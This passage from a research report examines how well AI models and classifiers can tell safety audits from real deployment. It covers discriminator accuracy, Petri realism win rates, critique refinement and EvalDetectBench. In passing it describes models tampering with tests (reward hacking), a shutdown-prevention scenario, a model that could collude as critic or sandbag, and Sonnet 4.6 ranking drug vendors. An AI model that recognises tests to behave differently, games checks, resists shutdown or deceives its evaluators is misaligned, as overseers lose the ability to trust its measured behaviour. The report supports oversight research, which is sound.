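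The discriminators were two pretrained text classifiers, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. Each took a prompt and an answer as input and predicted which model had written the answer. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Student | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before distillation | 0.778 ± 0.026 | 0.584 ± 0.119 |
| Qwen, after distillation | 0.598 ± 0.009 | 0.553 ± 0.045 |
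| Llama, before distillation | 0.649 ± 0.022 | 0.657 ± 0.049 |
| Llama, after distillation | 0.545 ± 0.004 | 0.499 ± 0.001 |

Both discriminators were less accurate at identifying the students after distillation, but their results differed on how much detectable difference remained. For the distilled Llama student, RoBERTa's result alone would have suggested that there was none, while DistilBERT, the smaller model, had an accuracy of 54.5% on the same student. DistilBERT also did much better than RoBERTa on the original Qwen student. RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely there, which suggests that it learned the task in some training runs and barely learned it in others, so an evaluator who trained it only once could have got either result.

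Some of the failures look like problems with the discriminators. Hasan also reports accuracy by prompt category for the distilled students, and it is exactly 0.500 in 13 of the 20 cases. Random guessing would rarely produce exactly 0.500 so often, but a discriminator that gave every item in a category the same label always would, because each prompt contributes one teacher answer and one student answer. These results are weak evidence that the answers are alike. Recording accuracy separately for teacher and student answers would reveal this failure, since accuracy would be 100% for one and 0% for the other.

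Hasan's third discriminator was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, prompted to pick the Qwen teacher's answer from a pair. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so Hasan showed each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which the Llama model chose the same answer both times. It was right on 65.8% of these pairs before distillation and 58.1% after.

The filter inflates the judge's accuracy by discarding every pair on which the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other. It kept only 64% of the pairs before distillation and 53% after. Over all pairs, the judge's accuracy was about 60% before and 54% after. DistilBERT's AUROC, the closest comparable measure, was 0.868 before and 0.658 after. The judge is many times larger than DistilBERT but was only prompted, whereas DistilBERT was trained on examples from both models.

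All these discriminators judged answers to one prompt at a time, but the definition allows a larger q, which lets an adversary combine evidence from several answers. DistilBERT's accuracy averaged 59.8% for the distilled Qwen student. If a discriminator were right that often on answers from each model, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 answers from the same model would identify that model about 84% of the time.

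### A control for leaked information

A discriminator can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the difference under study. If the teacher's answers came mostly from coding prompts and the student's from summaries, a classifier could identify the model from the topic. Hasan prevents this by giving both models the same prompts. As a control, Hasan also includes a discriminator that sees only the prompt and should therefore score near chance. High accuracy would mean the experimenter had made a mistake in building or splitting the data. Hasan does not report this control's accuracy, so readers cannot rule out such a mistake.

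Accuracy well below one half would also be a warning. If the training set contains the teacher's answer to a prompt and the held-out set contains the student's, a discriminator that memorised the prompt would label the held-out answer "teacher" and be wrong. Keeping both answers to each prompt on the same side of the split avoids this.

The control needs adapting for a chain of evaluations, because Hasan compares two models' outputs on the same inputs, while each link in the chain compares two input distributions for the same model. Even if no adversary could tell the student from the teacher, both might behave differently in deployment than on Hasan's prompts, which came from templates rather than real users.

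The equivalent control for a link is a discriminator given only the parts of the input that should stay the same. In the coding agent's chain, the link from P₁ to P₂ replaces simulated tools with real ones and leaves the system prompt and invented tasks unchanged, so a discriminator given only the system prompt and task should score near chance. If it scores 70%, the evaluator has also changed the tasks, and the accuracy of a discriminator given the full input no longer measures the effect of the tools alone.

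### Reporting a ladder of discriminators

These results suggest that an evaluator should report the accuracy of several discriminators for each link. The evaluator might start with a small text classifier and a classifier on summary features, then add a fine-tuned language model, and then an agent that can run commands. For each one, readers need to know what information it had access to, how much data it trained on, and how its results varied between training runs. The highest accuracy gives the best lower bound on TV, and readers could not recover it from an average over discriminators.

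Choosing the highest of several accuracies biases the result. If ten discriminators guess independently and each is tested at the 5% level, at least one will appear to succeed 40% of the time. To correct for this, the evaluator can pick the best discriminator on one set of inputs and measure its accuracy on another, or can raise the accuracy required for a detection, which for ten discriminators and 1,000 held-out items means going from 0.526 to about 0.541. An equivalence test that requires every discriminator to fall within the margin needs no such correction, because a discriminator whose true advantage is outside the margin will wrongly pass its own test at most 5% of the time.

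Even when accuracy stops rising along the ladder, the distributions may not be close, because a different kind of classifier may still tell them apart. For CaloDREAM's showers on the larger electron dataset, ten voxel networks had an average AUROC of 0.630, and ten summary networks averaged 0.524. Adding ten more fully connected networks of the same design would probably have changed little, yet the ResNet reached 0.802. Krause and colleagues used only fully connected networks on the photon and pion data, so a different kind of classifier might have found much larger differences there too.

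Discriminators can also reach the same accuracy by using different clues. Suppose that 10% of simulated inputs contain an impossible timestamp and, independently, 10% contain an invented package name. Real inputs contain neither. A discriminator that detects only one of these clues has an advantage of 0.10, whichever clue it is, so a ladder of such discriminators shows no improvement. Flagging inputs that contain either clue gives an advantage of 0.19. An evaluator can check for this by comparing which inputs the discriminators flag and by training another classifier on their combined scores.

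A plateau is more informative when the discriminators differ in their inputs, architecture, training and tools, because they are then less likely to all miss the same differences. Even then, another kind of discriminator might find a difference they missed. For example, on the coding tasks with invented Git identifiers, text classifiers of any size would score at chance, but a discriminator with a shell would score above chance.

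## The realism win rate, in which a language model picks out the audit

Most of the discriminators in the previous section learned from thousands of labelled examples. Language model auditors rarely have that many transcripts, so they usually prompt an existing model to act as the discriminator. In 2026, several groups measured the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the prompted model picks the audit over a real transcript. Their results depended heavily on which model they prompted.

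### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each audit begins with a seed instruction that describes a situation to create and the behaviour to look for. The auditor model simulates everything the model under test encounters, including the system prompt, tool definitions, user messages and tool outputs. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour.

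For example, a seed for coding agents may call for a repository with a test that no correct code could pass. When the agent lists the files or runs the tests, the auditor makes up the file listing or an error message. If the agent refuses to continue or says this looks like an evaluation, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, so one audit may have several branches.

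The invented details are often unconvincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) mentions suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool outputs and users who don't act like real ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before it is sent and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the filter and a set of rewritten seeds together reduced the rate of remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and asking it to compare transcripts can reveal some of this unstated recognition.

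### From pairwise comparison to win rate

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared audits with the institute's own Claude Code sessions. They gave a model one transcript of each kind, in random order, with one of eight prompts asking it to explain briefly which was more likely to be an evaluation. When the audits re-created ordinary tasks from those sessions, the most accurate judge, a preview version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.13. Most of the other models were right less than half the time. When the audits offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every judge picked the audit more often than the real session.

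The judges often mentioned the high stakes in their explanations for the sabotage audits. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake tool output, from suspicion caused by the task. If deployment contained the same tasks in the same proportions, they would arouse the same suspicion there, and the audit would still be representative. But models are probably not yet used for many of the riskiest tasks, so evaluators have few real transcripts to compare those audits with.

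*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) turned the comparison into a score for individual audits. The judge, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, compares an audit with each of a fixed set of real transcripts and ranks the two by realism. The audit's realism win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

They used two sets of real transcripts. One contained 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions. The other contained ten Claude Code sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Ten of the WildChat conversations involved harmful requests, and in the other ten the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

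### Real system prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to test whether real material makes audits more realistic. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which it could search and copy from. The audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model makes a test pass without doing the work properly. In each of five scenarios, the user asked the agent to fix a failing test that contained an impossible requirement, and told it not to change the tests.

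With ten audits per scenario, the average win rate against the Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. By the conversion in this report's first section, a win rate of 4.6% implies a TV of at least 0.70, and 32.8% implies at least 0.19. These are plug-in values, which ignore sampling error. The 50 audits and 25 sessions make 1,250 pairs, but the pairs reuse the same transcripts, and all the real sessions came from one person. If the true win rate were 37.8% instead of 32.8%, the lower bound on TV would drop from 0.19 to 0.13.

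The lower limit on TV fell because the judge made more mistakes, and TV itself may have fallen much less. All five seeds require the auditor to include an instruction like "please don't remove or modify the tests". A discriminator trained on a few dozen of these audits could learn to look for that instruction, and would then identify almost every audit unless the instruction is also common in real sessions. The win rate measures how well Sonnet 4.5 identifies audits without having seen others from the set. A model whose training data included Petri's published seeds might do better.

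Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test. The sample could also have been too small to detect a sizeable change, because with 50 audits in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates near one half is about 20 percentage points. Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, tampered slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

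Kissane and colleagues counted misbehaviour in both kinds of audit, so they need a discriminator only to compare the improved audits with real use.

Real material helped much less when the task itself looked like a test. In one scenario, the agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can prevent the shutdown. With the original seed and the library, the win rate against the mixed set was close to zero. A more detailed seed without the library raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

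Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank the harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than the Claude Code sessions. This bias was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro. A harmful audit may therefore lose most of its comparisons because the judge treats harmful requests as a sign of testing. Comparing the audit only with harmful real conversations would remove much of this effect.

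*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion post to this study, tried to improve the user's messages by giving the auditor a tool that wrote prompts in the style of WildChat users. It tested the tool on audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the judge saw only the first message, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but the win rate for whole conversations didn't improve. The judge's explanations cited unrealistic users in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still often cited the harmful subject matter and a story that unfolded too neatly. Realistic messages may still make an unrealistic conversation, so a chain that replaces one component at a time can have the same problem.

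### Refining each message with the model's own criticism

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to remove such signs during the audit itself. Their method, critique refinement, adds several steps before the auditor sends a message or a tool output:

1. The auditor drafts the message.
2. A copy of the model under test reads the conversation so far and the draft, and criticises whatever makes it look like an audit.
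3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the model under test compares the two drafts and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

In the main experiment, the auditor ran four of these processes in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism, and a knockout tournament chose the message to send. Over 149 seeds, this raised the realism win rate for all four models tested. The rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Each model judged the audits of itself. Even at these higher rates, TV is at least 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.63 for Opus 4.8.

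On Sonnet 4.6, refining drafts through sixteen rounds of criticism raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, whereas choosing among several uncriticised drafts barely changed it. In coding audits, combining refinement with DISH, the real agent harness, gave the highest win rate on all five models tested. For GPT-5.5, adding refinement to DISH raised the rate from 3% to 9%, which still implies a total variation distance of at least 0.58.

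Refinement also raised the average score for concerning behaviour for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered it for GPT-5.5. The refined audits were also longer, more gradual and less open about the harm involved, so the increases do not establish that the first three models had been behaving better because they recognised the tests. In one plain audit, the system prompt states that the model works for an illegal drug marketplace, and every model refuses to help. In the refined version, the prompt reads like one for ordinary shop software. Sonnet 4.6 searched for drugs and returned a ranked list of vendors before stopping a turn later, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

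Greater realism can also reduce measured misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. With the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic attributes this to the opportunities coming later and among more mundane details, so that some models missed them.

### Weak judges overrate the audits

In an appendix, Ahlqvist and colleagues report an earlier version of the experiment, with Opus 4.7 as the auditor throughout and up to eleven rounds of criticism. Each model again judged its own audits. The table adds the lower limit on TV for each win rate. For Haiku 4.5, whose win rates are above 50%, it uses the share of pairs the judge got right.

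| Model under test, also the judge | Win rate, plain Petri | TV at least | Win rate, refined | TV at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 0.18 | 83% | 0.42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 0.51 | 35% | 0.16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 0.76 | 11% | 0.53 |

Haiku 4.5 picked the plain audit as the more realistic transcript in two thirds of pairs, while Opus 4.7 did so in 3%. If an evaluator used a model like Haiku 4.5 to judge audits of a strong agent, they would conclude that the audits were more realistic than real transcripts, even though the agent itself could identify nearly all of the audits.

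Refinement raised Haiku 4.5's win rate to 83%, so reversing its answers makes it a better discriminator than before. If the goal is to make audits indistinguishable from deployment, the ideal win rate is 50%, and raising it above that makes the two easier to tell apart.

This also makes a result near 50% ambiguous. If weak judges consistently mistake audits for real use and strong judges consistently identify them, a judge of intermediate strength could score about 50% on audits that are easy to tell from deployment.

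The comparison in the table is confounded because the judge and the model under test both change from row to row. The tested model's replies make up much of each transcript, so Haiku 4.5's audits might simply be more realistic.

Two other experiments suggest that the judge matters more than the audited model. Kissane and colleagues report results for three Claude judges of different capability. They also varied the judge and the audited model separately. For one reward-hacking seed, they ran ten audits of Sonnet 4.5 and ten of DeepSeek v3.2, and had both models judge all 20. The two judges differed greatly in how well they identified audits, but which model was audited had little effect.

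In an August 2026 critique of the realism win rate, Menon had two models judge the same ten audits of Haiku 4.5 against the same ten WildChat conversations. The win rate was between 28% and 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, depending on the scenario, and between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5. The lower bound on TV is therefore 0.05 to 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5 and 0.63 to 0.70 with Opus 4.5. An evaluator who used only Sonnet 4.5 could have thought the audits were fairly close to real use.

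Newer models may find even more differences. The strongest realism judges Ahlqvist and colleagues used were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used two newer models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only to score other properties, such as whether the model under test says it is being evaluated. Opus 5's ratings of that property had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a human's, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4's. Having Opus 5 judge the existing pairs of audits and real transcripts would be a simple way to check whether the win rates fall further.

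### Optimising against the judge

Critique refinement uses the model under test to criticise the drafts, choose between them and judge the finished audit. Refinement may therefore favour audits whose flaws that model misses, and the final win rate might exaggerate the improvement. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but refinement and DISH each still raised them, and combining the two still gave the best result.

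This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model. But both judges could still miss the same differences, since both are language models given the same text and neither can run a command to check a file. A discriminator trained on the refined audits, or one with access to the tools, would be a more independent check.

Luck can also inflate an optimised score. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor about eight times as many turns, let it explore several branches, and picked the most realistic branch of each audit. The table shows the win rate of the chosen branches, first on the comparisons used to choose them and then on held-out comparisons.

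| Model under test, also the judge | Ordinary audit | Best branch, same comparisons | Best branch, held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

In the held-out comparisons, about half the apparent gain on Sonnet 4.6 remained, but none of the gain on Opus 4.8 did. These comparisons use new real transcripts but the same judge, so they correct for chance but not for differences the judge misses.

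One of the researchers also read 65 audits in which an automatic scorer had found signs of evaluation awareness, and rated how openly the model under test had expressed it. For nearly all of them, the researcher did not know whether the audit was plain or refined. The ratings were lower for the refined audits on every model. This check doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of realism, but it can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

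Optimising for realism can also weaken the test, because an auditor can make a conversation more realistic by never reaching the situation that the seed describes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on GPT-5.5, and by less on the other models. Ahlqvist and colleagues attributed the larger fall to GPT-5.5's criticism, which addressed the purpose of the particular seed in 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. The win rate still rose when they considered only the seeds that the refined audits had followed about as well as the plain audits had.

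Training the judge along with the simulator would give the simulator less opportunity to exploit fixed weaknesses in the judge. The companion post describes a GAN-like attempt in which one copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote user prompts and another was trained to tell them from real ones. The training was unstable and never converged, but the post suggests the method might work with more effort.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also warn of collusion. A model that behaves well only during tests could use its role as critic to leave a subtle sign of the audit in place while telling the evaluator that the conversation looked real. It could also deliberately make mistakes when judging pairs. They did not investigate this but saw no sign of it, and they expect evaluators could discover such behaviour in current and near-future models. Using a different model as critic and judge would reduce the risk, but a weaker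 model might miss signs that the model under test detects.

### The order of the two transcripts

Menon found that judges favour whichever transcript they see second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit's average win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it was shown second than when it was shown first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as reading like "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it was shown first, but as genuine research when it was shown second.

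The conversion to TV is invalid if the order of the transcripts is not balanced. Suppose a judge always picks the second transcript without reading either. An evaluator who always puts the audit first will measure a win rate of 0% and conclude that TV is 1, even if the two distributions are identical. If the evaluator uses each order equally often, the same judge has a win rate of 50%, and the limit on TV is correctly zero. Souly and colleagues randomised the order, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used both orders equally.

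Balancing makes the lower limit valid, but information is still lost when the judge's answer depends on the order. Suppose the win rate is 10% when the audit comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average of 30% gives a TV of at least 0.23. In at least 40% of pairs, the judge's answer changes with the order, so it is right in only one of the two orders. If it had answered correctly in both orders for all of those pairs, the win rate would have been at most 10% and the limit at least 0.55. Asking the judge how confident it is, and averaging its confidence over the two orders, might recover some of this information.

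Ahlqvist and colleagues supplied each transcript as a file containing the conversation, the system prompt and the tool definitions. Changing the order of these parts altered the win rates, especially with Opus 4.7 as the judge, although DISH still appeared to help. Balancing the order of the two transcripts does not remove this effect.

They also found that win rates can contradict one another. In one set of audits that re-created ordinary coding tasks, plain Petri won 15.8% of comparisons with real sessions and DISH won 13.6%. But when Opus 4.7 compared the two kinds of audit directly, DISH won 59% of the time. The contradiction appeared within a single task for 13 of 250 combinations of task and set-up. In all 13, the judge's verdict on plain Petri against the real session depended on which was shown first.

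TV obeys the triangle inequality, so it can't produce such contradictions in the same way. Win rates don't obey it, so an evaluator can't add them up along a chain. Each win rate can be converted to a lower bound on TV, but adding the lower bounds for the links gives no upper bound for the whole chain.

### One transcript, two or many

Menon also had the judges rate transcripts one at a time, from 0 for definitely synthetic to 10 for definitely real, and averaged three ratings of each. No audit had a higher average than any real transcript, so ranking by these ratings would give a win rate of 0%. When the same judges compared transcripts in pairs, the win rates were up to 45%, even with the order balanced. Menon concludes that win rates often make audits look more realistic than they are, and recommends using them alongside other measures.

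The more accurate method gives the better lower bound on TV distance. A judge that sees both transcripts could rate each one separately and compare the ratings, so the best possible pairwise judge is at least as accurate as any method based on single ratings. Sonnet 4.5's pairwise answers were therefore far less accurate than the transcripts allowed. Similarly, among the calorimeter classifiers, a network given every voxel did worse than one given only summary features.

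Menon's experiment is small, with five audits for each of two scenarios and ten real transcripts. If the distributions were identical and no ratings tied, all five audits would rank below all ten real transcripts only about once in 3,000 tries, so the difference is almost certainly real. But it may not be interesting, because a judge could have relied on the format. The audits were sessions with a coding agent, while the real transcripts were shorter conversations from WildChat.

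Kissane and colleagues had more trouble with single ratings, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated their real Claude Code sessions as tests and its ratings clustered around a few values. The win rate varied more smoothly from audit to audit, so it was more useful for finding small improvements. A smooth scale matters less for detecting a difference, because the tester can choose the threshold that best separates the two sides on one set of transcripts and measure its accuracy on another.

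They also tried showing the judge many transcripts at once, only one of them from an audit, but dropped the idea for two reasons. Agent transcripts are long, so the comparisons often exceeded the judge's context window or their usage limits. The judge could also take the shortcut of looking for the odd one out. Some of its responses included the observation that the audit was much longer than the other transcripts, which was only because most WildChat conversations are short.

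An evaluator measuring how realistic an audit seems would want to exclude length as a clue. A test of distance should use length if deployment conversations are generally shorter, but length is misleading if only the sampled conversations are, and a broader sample of real transcripts would fix that. Seeing many real transcripts also lets the judge learn what deployment looks like, as a trained discriminator does. An agent that remembers its earlier sessions would have the same advantage.

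## EvalDetectBench and the effect of prompts and data sources

Researchers also measure evaluation awareness by showing a model one transcript at a time and asking whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested nine frontier models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 on all transcripts and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

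*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach but examines how the wording of the question and the source of the deployment transcripts affect the results. It finds that these choices can introduce biases larger than the differences between the models being compared. A capable discriminator can fail because the question was badly chosen. It can also succeed for an irrelevant reason if the transcripts were badly chosen.

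### Twelve judges and 746 transcripts

Their suite has 413 evaluation transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 deployment transcripts, mostly public coding-agent sessions and chats. The judge reads a transcript followed by a probe question, which it must answer with one of two labels. With K probe questions, the transcript's score is

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K,

where vₖ is 1 if the judge's answer to question k means "evaluation" and 0 otherwise. The AUROC compares these scores between evaluation and deployment transcripts.

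The table gives the results for eight of the 12 judges and the lower bound on TV that each result implies, using the same conversion as for win rates. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved the same bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, while studying how to tell AI-written text from human writing.

| Judge | AUROC | TV at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
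| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The other four judges, all open-weight models, had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. Sampling error could weaken these results slightly. With this many transcripts, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.017, which could reduce the lower bound on TV from 0.31 to about 0.27. The newest judges date from March 2026, and each company's newer models did better than its older ones, so current models may well distinguish the transcripts better.

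These limits apply to the two pools of transcripts that Li and colleagues assembled, and the way they assembled the pools accounts for part of the distance between them. Agents produced 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluation transcripts. A discriminator that only checked whether a transcript came from an agent would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that public transcripts are unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

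### Choosing the questions for each judge

Needham and colleagues chose five probe questions from a pool of 28 by weighing performance against cost for GPT-4.1, then used the same five for every model. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions and chose a separate set for each judge. Seventeen of the 20 ask more or less directly whether the interaction is an evaluation. The other three are indirect. For example, one asks whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world.

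For each judge, EvalDetectBench set aside 20% of the transcripts for calibration, keeping the same proportions of evaluation to deployment and of chat to agent transcripts. It tried all 21,699 sets of up to five questions on this slice and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

The chosen sets varied so much that no question was in the sets for all six of the judges examined most closely. A question about who benefits from the interaction was in the sets for five of them, but GPT-5.4 answered it no better than chance. An evaluator who asked only that question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell evaluation from deployment, although its AUROC with better questions was 0.83.

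GPT-5.4's answers about the same transcripts also depended on the question. It almost never gave measuring performance as the motive for transcripts from a software engineering benchmark and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, but it answered "benchmark" at least 89% of the time when asked whether they came from a benchmark or from production. Both answers make sense because these benchmarks consist of practical work, but only the second helps identify the evaluations.

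Choosing questions for each judge raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set for three of the six judges and made no difference for the other three. For a judge that went from 0.80 to 0.88, the lower bound on TV would rise from 0.37 to 0.51, with no change in the model or the transcripts. An evaluator can't know in advance which judges a fixed set will suit, so a low score from one prompt is weak evidence that the distributions are close.

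When 21,699 sets are compared on only about 130 calibration transcripts, the best set's score is bound to be partly luck, so Li and colleagues tested the method on held-out transcripts with four judges. With at least three or four questions, the chosen sets matched or beat the fixed set for three judges and came close to it for GPT-5.4. They also beat the average of 500 random sets of the same size. The held-out AUROC stopped rising at five to seven questions, which shows only that more questions of the same kind didn't help.

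### Recognising the author instead of the setting

The second bias comes from the generator, Li and colleagues' term for the model that wrote the replies in a transcript. Evaluators usually collect deployment transcripts from several models, and a judge may respond to a model's style instead of signs of deployment.

To measure this effect, they took real coding sessions with six models and had six models judge all of them. Each of the 36 combinations had about 50 transcripts, scored with two probe questions. They then divided each score into five parts:

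score = overall mean + generator effect + judge effect + interaction + residual.

All these transcripts came from deployment, so the generator should have made no difference to the scores, but it accounted for 11.25% of their variance. The judge accounted for 27.08%, and the interaction between generator and judge for 3.21%. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment, with a gap of 0.155 from the other generators on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges gave similar scores to models from their own family and to other models, with means of 0.498 and 0.521 respectively.

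To check whether people bring different tasks to different models, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and compared two versions, one with the original model's reply and one with a new reply by the judge. The average scores for the six groups of sessions spanned 0.147 with the original replies and 0.096 with the judge's. The order of the groups also changed. Opus 4.5's sessions looked the least like evaluations with its own replies, but the most like evaluations with the judge's. The tasks do differ somewhat, but style accounts for more of the effect.

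Replacing the last one, three, five or nine messages of a session with the judge's own did not steadily reduce the generator's share of the variance, which stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. The session still contained the original model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them.

A trained discriminator can exploit style much more effectively than these prompted judges did. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned classifier was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chatbots had written a text, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports accuracies of around 80 to 90% in identifying which of two models had polished a research abstract.

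An evaluator comparing invented coding tasks with real ones might run the agent under test on the invented tasks but take the real transcripts from users of another company's model. A discriminator with 85% accuracy at recognising which model wrote the replies then has an advantage of 0.70 on this link, even if the tasks are identical. This is a valid lower bound on the TV between the two sets of transcripts, but the agent will never encounter most of that difference, because it writes its own replies in deployment. EvalDetectBench has a similar imbalance, because its evaluation transcripts mostly contain the judge's own replies, while its largest deployment source contains replies from 29 models.

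Format can mislead a discriminator in the same way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate benchmark questions from casual user messages. When user messages were rewritten in a benchmark's format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. The figure fell to 7.2% for a second classifier, whose training data included evaluation prompts and user messages in both formats. All the casual evaluation prompts in that data came from one dataset of dialogues, so the second classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than evaluations in general.

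### A correction and its limits

The simplest remedy is to use deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family, which Li and colleagues recommend. For evaluators who don't have enough of them, they propose adjusting the scores. They group the deployment transcripts by generator family and by whether they are chats or agent sessions. If a transcript in group k has score s, its corrected score is

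s′ = 0.9 s + 0.1 [ m + σ (s − mₖ)/σₖ ],

where mₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of scores in the group, and m and σ are those for deployment transcripts from the judge's own family. The term in brackets moves every group onto the scale of the judge's own family. They give it a weight of only 10% because some groups are small and their averages are noisy. If a group's mean is 0.20 higher than that of the judge's own family, the correction reduces the gap to 0.18.

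This small adjustment raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six judges with suitable data and brought it closer to its value on same-family transcripts alone. In this suite, mixing generators therefore seems to have made AUROC understate the judges' ability to discriminate.

Ties may explain some of the increase. A score based on five yes-or-no answers has only six possible values, so many evaluation and deployment transcripts have equal scores. The correction breaks those ties by slightly shifting only the deployment scores.

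A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge answers one question and flags half of the evaluation transcripts. It flags 40% of the deployment transcripts from its own family and 60% of those from another family, in equal numbers. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The correction lowers the other family's scores from 1 to 0.98 and from 0 to −0.02, so an evaluation transcript now scores higher than every transcript from that family that it used to tie with. The AUROC rises to 0.625, although it would be only 0.55 if all the deployment transcripts came from the judge's own family.

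An evaluator shouldn't convert a corrected AUROC into a limit on TV, because the correction uses the knowledge that a transcript came from deployment, which a discriminator has to guess. The evidence for the 10% weight is also weak. The rank correlation between the corrected results and the same-family results rose from 0.83 to 0.89, which for six judges means two pairs of adjacent judges swapped instead of three. Li and colleagues describe the method as a pragmatic correction without known error bounds.

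### Whether asking gives an upper bound

Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on evaluation awareness. They argue that if a model can't distinguish evaluation from deployment when asked, it is unlikely to do so without being asked. One of the two assumptions they mention is that the model answers honestly. Nobody has tested this assumption in this setting, and a model that deliberately underperformed would violate it.

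The other assumption is that asking the question doesn't distort the answer. *Concept Poisoning* points out that the question "Is this an evaluation?" is itself evidence of an evaluation. Li and colleagues use AUROC partly for this reason, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. This helps less with yes-or-no answers. If the question leads a judge to answer "evaluation" every time, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.5, even if the judge detected differences. The question can therefore cause a model's ability to be underestimated as well as overestimated.

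The claim also requires a prompt that brings out what the model can do, and the results on question choice show that a reasonable prompt may fail to. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, was right 57.5% of the time when asked whether prompts came from testing or deployment. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.996 on the same task. A simpler classifier stayed near chance, and information in the activations may not affect what the model does. Still, the model's answers clearly did not give an upper bound on the information inside it.

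Rewriting the prompts reduced Gemma's accuracy to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues treat this as a collapse, but if Gemma's answers were reversed, it would be a better discriminator than it was before the prompts were rewritten.

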